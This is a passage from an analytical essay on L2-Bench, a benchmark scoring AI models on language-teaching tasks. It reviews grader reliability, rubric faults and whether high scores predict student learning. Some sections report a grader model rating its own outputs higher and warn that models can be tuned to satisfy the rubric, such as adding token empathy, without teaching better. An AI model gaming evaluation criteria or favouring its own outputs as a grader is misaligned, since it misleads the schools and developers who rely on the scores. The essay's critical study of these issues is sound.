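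Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, so removing the criteria did not measurably reduce it. Without the criteria or the answer, reliability fell to 0.628 and marks rose by an average of 7.4% of the maximum. A mathematics question was an exception, presumably because the graders could work out the answer themselves.

This study doesn't justify dropping L2-Bench's criteria and keeping only its reference answers. An official answer to a physics question largely settles what is correct, but a reference lesson plan is one good plan among many. Essays are a closer comparison, and they were the weak point in this study. The six writers' essays received nearly the same marks whether graders had a rubric with as many as 26 levels, only a key, or no guidance. The essays may have been equally good, or the graders may have been unable to tell good prose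 from mediocre prose. Lin had no human markers, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

For the same reason, Lin's finding that the choice of grader hardly matters may not extend to lesson plans. In the exam study, the choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in marks. But when Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade research reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's system an average of 62% and Gemini 3 Flash gave it 77%. A grader has much more to decide when marking a research report than when marking an exam answer against a key.

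### Different places to draw the line

Graders can notice the same things in a response and still give different verdicts. In *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), three models scored 12 school science units on nine criteria, from 0 to 3, and gave reasons. Two science education experts then said whether they accepted each score and its reasoning. They accepted 86.1% of the reasoning but only 69.6% of the scores.

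The gap between accepted reasoning and accepted scores was largest for Claude Sonnet 4, the strictest of the three models. The experts accepted 81.6% of its reasoning but only 37.0% of its scores. They accepted 87.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, the highest rate, but this is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because all 12 units came from respected programmes and Gemini gave them an average of 2.96 out of 3. A grader that gave every unit full marks would probably have done about as well, so a fair test needs to include some bad units.

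The experts also disagreed with each other. Kappa between them ranged from about 0.29 for physical science to 0.49 for earth science. In one lesson, eight- and nine-year-olds build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert gave it a 3 because the children predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1 because nothing prompts the children to use ideas such as force, and feared that the lesson could turn into arts and crafts. Both experts understood the lesson but disagreed about how explicitly a science lesson has to mention the science, so a more careful reading by a human or a model won't resolve the disagreement.

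Borderline responses also caused inconsistent grading in L2-Bench's stability test. The team examined 101 cases in which a grader's three verdicts were not unanimous, and attributed 41 of them to responses near the line between pass and fail. With a yes-or-no criterion, graders don't have to choose between a 3 and a 4, but they still have to decide how good a response must be to pass.

### Vague, compound and conditional criteria

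In another 21 of the 101 cases, the criterion was ambiguous, which rewording can often fix. "Makes use of key language where appropriate", worth 6 points in L2-Bench, leaves unclear which language is key and when it is appropriate. For a practice conversation about ordering food, "Uses at least three of the phrases listed in the task" would be much easier to apply consistently, though a chatbot might earn the points by using phrases where they don't belong.

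A compound criterion combines several requirements under a single pass-or-fail verdict. One of L2-Bench's 10-point criteria for assessments requires the mark scheme to show acceptable answers, the marks available and how to award them, along with rubrics and grade thresholds where relevant. If a scheme has everything except a threshold, one grader may pass it for being nearly complete and another may fail it, so their scores would differ by 10 points even though they agree about what the scheme contains.

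Graders can also apply conditional criteria inconsistently. One such criterion gives 7 points for including rubrics for spoken and written work "if part of the test". On a multiple-choice vocabulary test, a grader could reasonably pass the response because nothing is missing, or fail it because there are no rubrics. If the grader fails it, an otherwise perfect mark scheme earns 10 of the 17 points for that sub-competency, or 59%. L2-Bench's grader must answer true or false. The "cannot assess" option in Rao and Callison-Burch's software would help, because the software can then leave the criterion out of the score.

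Negative criteria can confuse people as well as models. L2-Bench penalises a response that "is not appropriate for the available resources", and the grader has to answer "true" to record the fault. The practitioners chose between Pass and Fail, and under the scoring formula a Pass on this criterion means that the response has the fault. Anyone who clicked Fail because the response was unsuitable would have recorded the opposite of what they meant. The team's training may have prevented this mistake. Among the automatic graders, confusion over negatives accounted for 11 of the 101 unstable cases. It would be safer to word the criterion as "Assumes equipment the school doesn't have", with the options "yes" and "no".

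Overlapping criteria also magnify a grader's mistakes. If a grader misjudges the level of the music lesson, its verdicts on all three criteria that depend on level may be wrong in the same direction. Errors on unrelated criteria, by contrast, partly cancel out over a long rubric.

Finding such faults automatically is difficult. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* lists nine types of fault, including subjective wording, compound criteria and redundancy. Its team planted faults in 60 rubrics written by experts and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each. The model was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the unaltered rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier reached 75.0%, but it compared each altered rubric with its original, which a benchmark's authors don't have. The study didn't test whether the planted faults made graders disagree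 more.

In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence that wording matters. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether chatbots set up by 27 teachers behaved as the teachers had specified. Two researchers compared the model's ratings with their own on 58 exchanges, using four criteria and a four-point scale. They then clarified the instructions and the descriptions of the scale's levels, and repeated the comparison. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, rose from 0.806 to 0.883. Most of the gain came from the criterion for whether the chatbot kept to its assigned character and tone, on which kappa rose from 0.604 to 0.832.

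The improvement is probably real, but it may be smaller on other exchanges. The researchers rewrote the instructions after seeing the model's errors on these 58 exchanges, then tested the new instructions on the same ones. A test on new exchanges would show how much of the gain carries over.

### Self-preference

L2-Bench uses a Claude model as its grader, and the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.7, leads GPT 5.4 by 1.4 points. For grader bias alone to produce this lead, the grader would have to mark about one in eleven of Opus 4.7's failures as passes while grading GPT 5.4 without bias.

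Edgell and colleagues compared two graders from unrelated model families, Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. The graders agreed on 92.3% of 326 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.764. The team reasonably concludes that the verdicts don't depend on one family of models. But all the responses graded in this comparison came from Sonnet 4.6, so it can't show whether a Claude grader favours Claude models over others.

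The reference answers may also introduce bias. Language models drafted them before experts revised them, and the grader uses them as a guide, so a response that resembles the drafting model's work may have an advantage. Changing the grader wouldn't remove this bias. Haiku 4.5 came seventh of nine, so any advantage for Claude models isn't large enough to move a weaker one far up the ranking.

Other studies found no sign that model graders favour their own family's answers. In Lin's study, each family of graders gave slightly higher marks to the other family's answers. Among the research reports, Google's system led OpenAI's by 7.2 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them and by only 3.9 when Google's own Gemini 3 Flash did. The smaller lead was not statistically significant, so the choice of grader could still change a reader's conclusion about which system was better.

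Regrading all 27,000 L2-Bench responses with DeepSeek V3.2 could largely settle the matter. This would cost $54 at the team's estimate of $0.002 per task, or about $1,000 if the estimate is actually per criterion. It would also better test the scores for individual skills. On the 326 criteria, the two graders' rankings of 11 competencies by pass rate correlated at only 0.196. Weak agreement was likely because the pass rates were all high and close together, as the team points out. Each competency also had only about 30 criteria, so a single verdict could move a pass rate by 3 points. Still, a developer deciding which skill to improve can't yet assume that another grader would give the same answer.

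### How grader error shrinks the gaps

Even an unbiased grader makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose a grader passes 95% of the criteria that a response truly meets and fails 80% of those it truly doesn't, so it wrongly passes the other 20%:

observed pass rate = 0.95 × true pass rate + 0.20 × (1 − true pass rate)

If a grader correctly passes 95% of met criteria and wrongly passes 20% of unmet ones, a model that truly meets 86% of criteria appears to meet 84.5%, and one that truly meets 84% appears to meet 83%. The gap between them shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.5, or 75% of its true size (0.95 − 0.20). This happens because the better model meets more criteria that can be wrongly failed, and the weaker model misses more that can be wrongly passed.

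At the rates estimated earlier for Sonnet 4.6, 94% and 78%, measured gaps between models would be 72% of their true size. Opus 4.7's 1.4-point lead over GPT 5.4 would then mean a true lead of about 1.9 points. This estimate is approximate because L2-Bench's scores also involve weights and penalties, and it assumes the practitioners' majority judgment is correct.

It also assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes with every model. Equal error shrinks the gaps between models but keeps their order, which unequal error can reverse. If the second model in the example writes polished replies that hide their faults, the grader might catch only 70% of its failures. Its observed pass rate would then rise from 83% to 84.6%, just ahead of the better model's 84.5%.

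L2-Bench's 95% confidence intervals, about 0.7 points either side of each score, do not include this uncertainty. The team calculated them from how much scores vary across the 1,000 tasks and across a model's three responses to each task. They indicate how much a score might change with a different sample of similar tasks, marked by the same grader. If the grader is too lenient about timings, it will be just as lenient on new tasks, so adding tasks would narrow the intervals without making the verdicts more accurate.

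Repeating the grading doesn't solve this either, because it removes only the mistakes a grader makes at random. In Lin's study, 73% of repeated marks were identical, and averaging three rounds left the main results unchanged. Repeated verdicts helped more in the conformal weighting study, perhaps because the grader saw each criterion in six different wordings, which can also reduce mistakes caused by one particular phrasing.

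The uncertainty left out of the published interval could easily be larger than the interval itself. About 75 of the 326 criteria in the grader test were failures, so the estimate that Sonnet 4.6 catches 78% of failures has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. For a model that truly fails 15% of criteria, that alone could move the score by 1.4 points in either direction, twice the published margin. If the grader is equally lenient with every model, most of this error would shift all the scores together, and the ranking would be more reliable than the scores. Edgell and colleagues accept that the gaps between the top models could be within this kind of error, and they plan to include it in future intervals.

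To measure how often the grader catches each model's failures, practitioners would need to mark responses from all nine models, not just Sonnet 4.6. Estimating each rate to within 5 percentage points would require about 260 failures per model. If a typical response fails three criteria, three practitioners would each need to mark nearly 90 responses per model. At 10 minutes per response, this would take them about 400 hours in total, somewhat less than the original practitioner study at its planned pace.

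## Whether a high score means better teaching

Even if every grader agreed on every criterion, a school choosing a model for lesson planning wouldn't know whether its students would learn more from the highest-scoring plans or whether those plans only look better to someone using the rubric.

### Four conclusions from one score

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test, so the same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. He described two main threats to validity. A test may leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as a driving test would if it never required reversing. Its scores may also depend on something it is not meant to measure, for example if graders reward long answers.

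From a high score on L2-Bench, a teacher might conclude any of four things:

- The criteria cover the skill of designing language lessons.
- Experts would also judge the higher-scoring responses to be better.
- The model would do as well with other classes and in other countries.
- Students learn more from higher-scoring materials.

Edgell and colleagues place the last of these outside the benchmark's scope, but they cite Messick when they call the automatic grader's agreement with practitioners "strong validity evidence". That agreement shows that software can apply the criteria in place of practitioners. Because the grader and the practitioners used the same list, their agreement can't show that the criteria are the right ones. Support for any of the four conclusions has to come from other evidence.

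### The July 2026 results

The team published a table of nine models' overall percentage scores, along with their scores on tasks set in classrooms with scarce or ample resources and on tasks for primary or adult learners.

| Model | Overall | Scarce resources | Ample resources | Primary | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.1 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
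| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 81.3 | 84.3 | 84.6 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.2 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 78.5 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.8 | 50.9 | 58.1 | 62.7 | 66.6 |
| Magistral Small | 50.7 | 35.0 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 51.3 |

No newer models have been added to the list. In late November 2026, Edgell and colleagues still promised on the benchmark's website that a leaderboard would follow "shortly".

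Knight and Edgell (2026), in *Which LLM do you think is best for language learning?*, write that the models did "noticeably worse" with younger learners and scarce resources. The table gives little support for the claim about age, since the five leading models scored slightly higher for primary learners than for adults. Scarce resources lowered most scores, but by 3 points or less for the top seven models, and GPT 5.4's score rose. Some of the drop may come from the weights, because the penalty for assuming unavailable equipment doubles when resources are scarce.

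The two weakest models had much more trouble. Magistral Small scored 50.7% overall but no more than 40.2% at any resource level, including a middle group that the table omits. It must therefore have scored far higher on tasks that include little information about resources. A detailed request gives a model more to take into account, and small models seem to lose track of it.

All the models did relatively well at planning lessons and activities, and worse at conversation, feedback and evaluating performance. GPT 5.4, second overall, was weaker at conversation than Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.7 was slightly behind other models in managing activities, presenting language points and assessing students. But the competency a task requires accounts for only 9% of the variation in Opus 4.7's scores and 19% in Magistral Small's. Most of the variation is between tasks that require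 the same competency, so a model's average score for lesson planning only roughly predicts how good its next lesson plan will be.

On the 267 hardest tasks, the large models scored between 69.9% and 73.4%. A drop was inevitable, because the team defined a task as hard if the top three models all scored below 80% on it. The result helps find tasks that can still distinguish between strong models, but it doesn't show how those models would cope with a class that teachers consider difficult.

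GPT 5.4 falls from second to fourth, behind both Gemini models, when the team adjusts scores for length. Whether the adjusted ranking is fairer depends on what the extra words contain. A long plan may include instructions that a new teacher needs, or it may make one good activity hard to find among two pages of advice. Most criteria reward including something and few penalise excess, so the unadjusted score favours thoroughness over ease of use. A teacher with ten minutes to prepare might reasonably prefer the adjusted ranking.

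All nine models also broke some of the universal criteria, for instance by ignoring cultural sensitivities or assuming equipment the school lacked. These faults barely lower the total, so even a score of 85.5% does not guarantee that a teacher can use a response without reading it first.

Knight and Edgell say the top models reach "human-level responses on many tasks", but the ranking includes no teachers. Like the physicians who scored 13% on HealthBench, teachers working alone might score below most of these models without being worse at teaching.

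### Points that nearly every response earns

The criteria on surface qualities such as formatting, which nearly every response meets, hardly affect the ranking, but they raise every score. Suppose they account for 30% of the positive points and every response meets them. Leaving penalties aside:

score = 30% + 70% × share of the remaining points earned

Under this assumption, Opus 4.7 would have earned 79.3% of the remaining points, GPT 5.4 77.3% and Magistral Small 29.6%. Opus 4.7's lead over GPT 5.4 would grow from 1.4 percentage points to 2.0. Magistral Small's original score is well over half of Opus 4.7's, but it would have earned little more than a third as many of the points that require some teaching skill.

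The true share of surface criteria may be higher or lower than 30%. Whatever it is, a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model can do half of a lesson designer's job. The team could publish a second score that leaves out criteria with pass rates above, say, 95%, and keep the full score to check that new models haven't lost basic skills.

### Skills that the tasks leave out

Each L2-Bench task consists of one request and one reply. This format suits a lesson plan but not conversation or feedback. A learner may misunderstand a correction, or give an answer that shows the problem lies elsewhere, and a good teacher then changes approach. One reply can't show whether a model would do the same. Knight and Edgell acknowledge that exchanges over several turns are particularly important and plan to add them. For now, the models' low scores for conversation are hard to interpret, because the single-reply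 format and the faulty criteria for that skill may both have contributed.

The benchmark's five source frameworks also limit what it covers. A teacher preparing 60 students for a national exam in translation may rely on skills that none of the five describes. Edgell and colleagues reply that the frameworks, though written in Europe, now have users around the world, and that the Common European Framework is an international reference point. But wide use doesn't prove that the frameworks include everything teachers value. The tasks also concern only British and American English.

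Edgell and colleagues describe education as more than instruction, and mention socialisation, care and security. A few criteria deal with empathy and motivation, but none could measure whether a shy student starts to speak in class after a term, because that takes months and a relationship with the teacher. The first conclusion, about coverage, is fairly safe for the written work of planning lessons and making materials, but much weaker for language teaching as a whole.

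### Comparing scores with expert judgement

L2-Bench's practitioners also chose between reference answers and AI responses. Edgell and colleagues don't use these preferences in their main argument for validity, although a choice between whole responses depends less on the criteria than a set of pass-or-fail verdicts does. The preferences aren't fully independent of the criteria, which the practitioners had already read and rated for each task.

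Even a clear preference for the reference answers would not settle whether a high score means better teaching, because experts who write these answers to meet every criterion may also improve them in ways that no criterion mentions. A preference for the AI responses would be just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the criteria missed something or that a particular reference answer was poor. A more direct test would be to give teachers two AI responses to the same request, one with a much higher score than the other, and ask which they would rather use. If they chose the higher-scoring response only slightly more than half the time, the score would be a poor guide to expert judgement.

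Two studies from 2026 show how much judgements of the same teaching can differ. In *What Platform Scores Miss*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 22 medical students in Guangzhou talk to eight AI agents. Each agent covered one chapter of an endocrinology course and played a role, such as a patient or a senior doctor. The commercial platform that hosted the agents marked each of the 167 conversations using undisclosed rules. The researchers then scored the conversations on a 100-point rubric covering eight qualities, including accuracy, guidance and safety.

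The agent in third place on the platform came last on the rubric, with 60.6 points, and the agent in fourth place came first, with 91.6. The rankings can differ this much because the platform scores measure the student's performance, while the rubric scores measure the agent's teaching. A student can answer well in a conversation that covers very little. A university that picked agents by their platform scores would have kept the one that did worst on the rubric.

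Claude Opus 4.8 gave the rubric scores, and the researchers compared 40 of them with one medical education expert's marks. The totals had a correlation of 0.61, so the grader and the expert broadly agreed but often differed on individual conversations. Scores also depended on which model did the grading, with Claude giving full marks on 17% of its separate judgements and Qwen 2.5 on 51%. The researchers chose Claude because its scores were the most spread out, but that spread is useful only if it reflects real differences in quality.

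Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, compared human and machine feedback in a programming course. Nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 wrote comments on 90 students' descriptions of what short programs do. Three researchers, who didn't know who had written each comment, gave it 0 to 2 points on each of five criteria:

- acknowledging what the student got right
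- identifying a mistake
- giving guidance
- not revealing the answer
- sounding like part of a conversation

The model averaged 8.50 out of 10, higher than all but two of the assistants, whose averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63. The model was also more consistent, with 79% of its comments scoring at least 8, compared with 62% of the assistants'. However, every assistant sometimes wrote a better comment than the model.

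Chen and colleagues say their scores matched their own sense of good feedback. This is weak support for the rubric, since they wrote it. They also found that comments totaling 8 or more were generally acceptable, but a 0 on any one criterion made a comment unacceptable. A comment with four 2s and a 0 also totals 8, so the total can place an unusable comment in the same band as a good one. They would also give guidance the most weight and might drop the criterion on conversational language, which nearly every comment met.

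When o1 graded the same comments, it gave its own comments higher marks than the researchers had, and the assistants' comments lower marks. This is clearer evidence of self-preference than the studies of exam answers and research reports. It strengthens the case for regrading the L2-Bench responses with another company's model, though it doesn't prove that the benchmark's Claude grader favours Claude models.

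### Trials that measured learning

The study of feedback didn't test whether students learned more from the higher-scoring comments. Chen and colleagues expect a randomised trial of the model's feedback to have positive results. But the earlier trials they review give reasons for caution, mainly that students often do better while they have help and then lose the advantage.

In one of those trials, Meyer and colleagues had 459 learners of English, aged about 16, write an essay and then revise it, some with feedback from GPT-3.5 and others with only a general instruction to revise. The feedback improved the revised essays by 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect. On a new essay, the advantage was 0.13 and could have been due to chance. The students rated the feedback as far more useful than the general instruction.

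Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern among 257 programming students. An AI system's explanations of error messages raised their assignment scores, but almost all the benefits disappeared when the researchers withdrew the explanations. In another programming trial, by Pankiewicz and Baker, 81% of students called such feedback very or extremely useful. Students finished their assignments faster with it but did no better on a later test without it. These students may have overestimated the feedback's lasting effect, and an expert who reads a helpful comment can easily do the same.

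In an encouraging 2025 trial, Eedi, an online mathematics platform used in British schools, and Google DeepMind tested LearnLM, Google's family of models for teaching, with 165 secondary school students. When students made a mistake, they received a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor or a chat with LearnLM. Human tutors supervised the model's messages. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, the success rates on questions from the next topic were 66% after LearnLM, 61% after a human tutor and 56% after a hint.

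These questions came after the help had ended, so they are better evidence of learning than a revised essay. Eedi suggests that LearnLM did well because it kept asking questions, a step that human tutors often skipped. If so, the trial supports asking questions as a criterion, which many tutoring rubrics already include. But Eedi offered this explanation after the results, and the trial didn't compare a version that asked questions with one that didn't. Edgell and colleagues say that a single industry-run trial of this size is not enough to justify wide use.

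Two Cambridge studies were less favourable to AI tutors. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) reports that teaching mathematics with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool had trouble giving high-quality feedback, a weakness that a rubric dominated by accuracy would have missed.

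In *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, Downes (2026) comments on the other study, by Ennion and McLellan. Students aged 16 to 18 worked on hard mathematics problems for two 20-minute sessions with a human tutor, Khan Academy's AI tutor or a search engine. Both tutors gave hints but withheld the answers. Zhang (2026), in *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that students with a human tutor solved the most problems, while those with the AI tutor reported making more effort. Afterwards, 5.8% of the students with a human tutor and 19.2% of those with the AI tutor felt stressed. Both tutors would earn points for such hints on many rubrics, so the difference in results may lie in how well each noticed a student's confusion. The study took place at a single college, and it doesn't show who learned more because it counted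 problems solved with help.

*One Click Away* describes a two-year trial of Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where students used it during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The researchers set it to coach students instead of giving answers. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that access to the tutor did not improve results beyond those from Khan Academy's ordinary exercises.

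This result counts against rubrics that always reward guiding questions, but it doesn't refute them, because the questions may have been poor or students may have ignored good ones. A benchmark grades a reply as if the student will read it and act on it.

A tutor can also change what students do in the rest of a course. In a trial with 2,379 students at a large American university, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave some classes access to an AI tutor (*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, 2026). Among classes taking the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online course system by 0.90. The researchers think the tutor may have displaced other learning activities, which could lower grades even if every reply was excellent.

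*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that students in Arizona responded better to another tutor, Goblins. About half of 6,000 middle school students used it for at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics than similar students who used it less or not at all. They may simply have been more motivated. But teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. These features, which L2-Bench doesn't score, probably encouraged students to use the tutor.

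How much a tool helps students also depends on who uses it. Stanford SCALE describes a trial in which 1,000 primary school students had human tutors, some of whom could choose from replies suggested by an AI system. The suggestions raised the share of students who mastered a topic by 4 percentage points overall, and by up to 9 points when the tutors had low ratings or little experience. The quality of the suggestions alone would not have predicted which students benefited most.

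### Linking scores to learning

No published study seems to have scored AI responses with expert criteria and shown that students learn more from the higher-scoring ones. The nearest attempt is a small part of *What Platform Scores Miss* that compares eight agents' rubric scores with students' exam marks on the chapter each agent taught. One of the highest-scoring agents taught the chapter with the lowest exam marks, and the two lowest-scoring agents taught chapters with high marks.

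This is weak evidence that the rubric fails. Each agent had a different chapter, and some chapters are harder than others. Most students had nearly full marks, and the researchers had no earlier test of what the students already knew. With only eight agents, a correlation would also have to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance.

An easy first step would be to score the conversations from a completed trial, such as Eedi's, and check whether students did better on the next topic after higher-scoring help. The answer would still be uncertain, because a badly confused student may get a worse conversation and also fail the next question. An experiment can remove this problem by randomly assigning replies to students.

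For tutoring, the experiment could run inside an existing platform. When a student makes a mistake, the software would write two replies, and a grader would score both against the criteria. If the scores were far apart and a teacher judged both replies safe, the software would send one at random. The student would then try a new problem without help, and another a few weeks later. If 61% of students succeeded after the lower-scoring reply, detecting a rise to 66% after the higher-scoring one with the usual 80% probability would take about 1,450 students per group. A large platform could recruit that many in a term.

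Lesson plans need a larger study because a whole class receives the same plan. If classes have 25 students and 15% of the variation in test results lies between classes, detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 72 classes per group, or 3,600 students in total. Testing the students beforehand as well would reduce that number. The researchers would also have to record how much each teacher changed the plan. A good teacher might repair a bad plan, and the difference between the plans' scores would then be a poor guide to the lessons students actually had.

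Large trials of AI tutoring are possible. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle school students to mathematics practice with or without AI support. Eedi's *Launched* announces a second trial with DeepMind, involving 1,525 students in ten schools over 12 weeks and using a standard mathematics test to measure learning. If the team also scored the tutor's messages against expert criteria, it could begin to test whether higher scores go with more learning. In language education, Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, had GPT-4 run interactive homework sessions for high school students of English. The same approach would suit sessions like these.

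Such a study would be more useful if it compared verdicts on each criterion rather than total scores. If replies that estimate the cause of an error led to better results but an encouraging opening made no difference, the benchmark's team could change the points accordingly. They would need to test the new weights on other students, because some criteria would appear to matter by chance.

### What happens when developers train on the criteria

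Knight and Edgell want the benchmark to influence what developers build, and Oxford University Press intends to release the tasks for free. Developers could then train models to meet the criteria. Messick thought the consequences of using a test were part of its validity, and one consequence here could be that scores rise faster than teaching improves.

In a 2025 experiment summarised by Chen and colleagues, Scarlatos and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on pairs of tutor replies to make it more likely to write replies like the better one in each pair. They chose the better reply using GPT-4o's marks on a six-criterion rubric and a separate model's prediction of whether the student would answer correctly. After training, the small model scored about as well as GPT-4o on the rubric and better on predicted correctness.

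The experiment shows that training on criteria can raise a small model's score to that of a much larger one. It is weaker evidence that the teaching improved, because the main results used the same measures as the training, and the students' success was only predicted. Two people who judged 50 cases also favoured the trained model, but their rubric marks correlated at only 0.15. Including predicted success in the training was still a sensible precaution, because it should make the model less likely to imitate replies that score well on the rubric but are likely to leave the student confused.

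A model can score higher without further training. In TutorMoments, a more detailed prompt quadrupled Claude Opus 4.8's score for encouraging harder thinking. Knowing the criteria can help people too. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which GPT-4's feedback scored higher than teachers', perhaps partly because the teachers hadn't seen the rubric.

A higher score may reflect better teaching or only replies tailored to the criteria. L2-Bench gives 7 points for understanding and empathy when a task involves a learner's emotions, and a model could earn them by opening every reply with a sympathetic sentence. The Guangzhou researchers wrote one agent's prompt to make it more empathetic. It scored 14.1 out of 15 for playing its role but only 5.3 out of 15 for covering the chapter, the lowest coverage score of the eight agents. They had no earlier version of that agent to compare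 it with, so the empathy may not have caused the poor coverage. But a developer who checked only the quality they had set out to improve would have missed the problem.

L2-Bench's team could protect the score by keeping some tasks and criteria secret and by using graders from several companies. They could also ask teachers to choose between a model's responses from before and after training. If the model's score rose by 10 points and teachers still chose its old responses half the time, the model would mostly have learned to satisfy the rubric.

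### Choosing a tool before the trials are finished

Supporters of expert criteria can reply that most schools don't need a prediction of learning gains. A school has to choose a tool this year, and by the time a long trial ends, the company may have replaced the model. Knight and Edgell report that the best model can cost about 100 times as much as some cheaper ones they tested. A school that mainly wants first drafts of lesson plans can use the scores to judge whether the expensive model is worth the money, since it needs to know whether the drafts meet its teachers' requirements and how much editing they need.

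This reply is good but limited, and it fits Messick's view that the evidence should match the use. A teacher doesn't need a trial to prefer a plan that fits a 45-minute lesson to one that doesn't, and a school doesn't need one to rule out a model that often breaches privacy rules.

However, the reply fits some criteria better than others. Realistic timings and respect for privacy are valuable in themselves. But L2-Bench gives an activity 6 points for offering more support in the early stages only because teachers expect that support to help students learn. If a trial showed that it didn't, there would be no reason to keep awarding the points.
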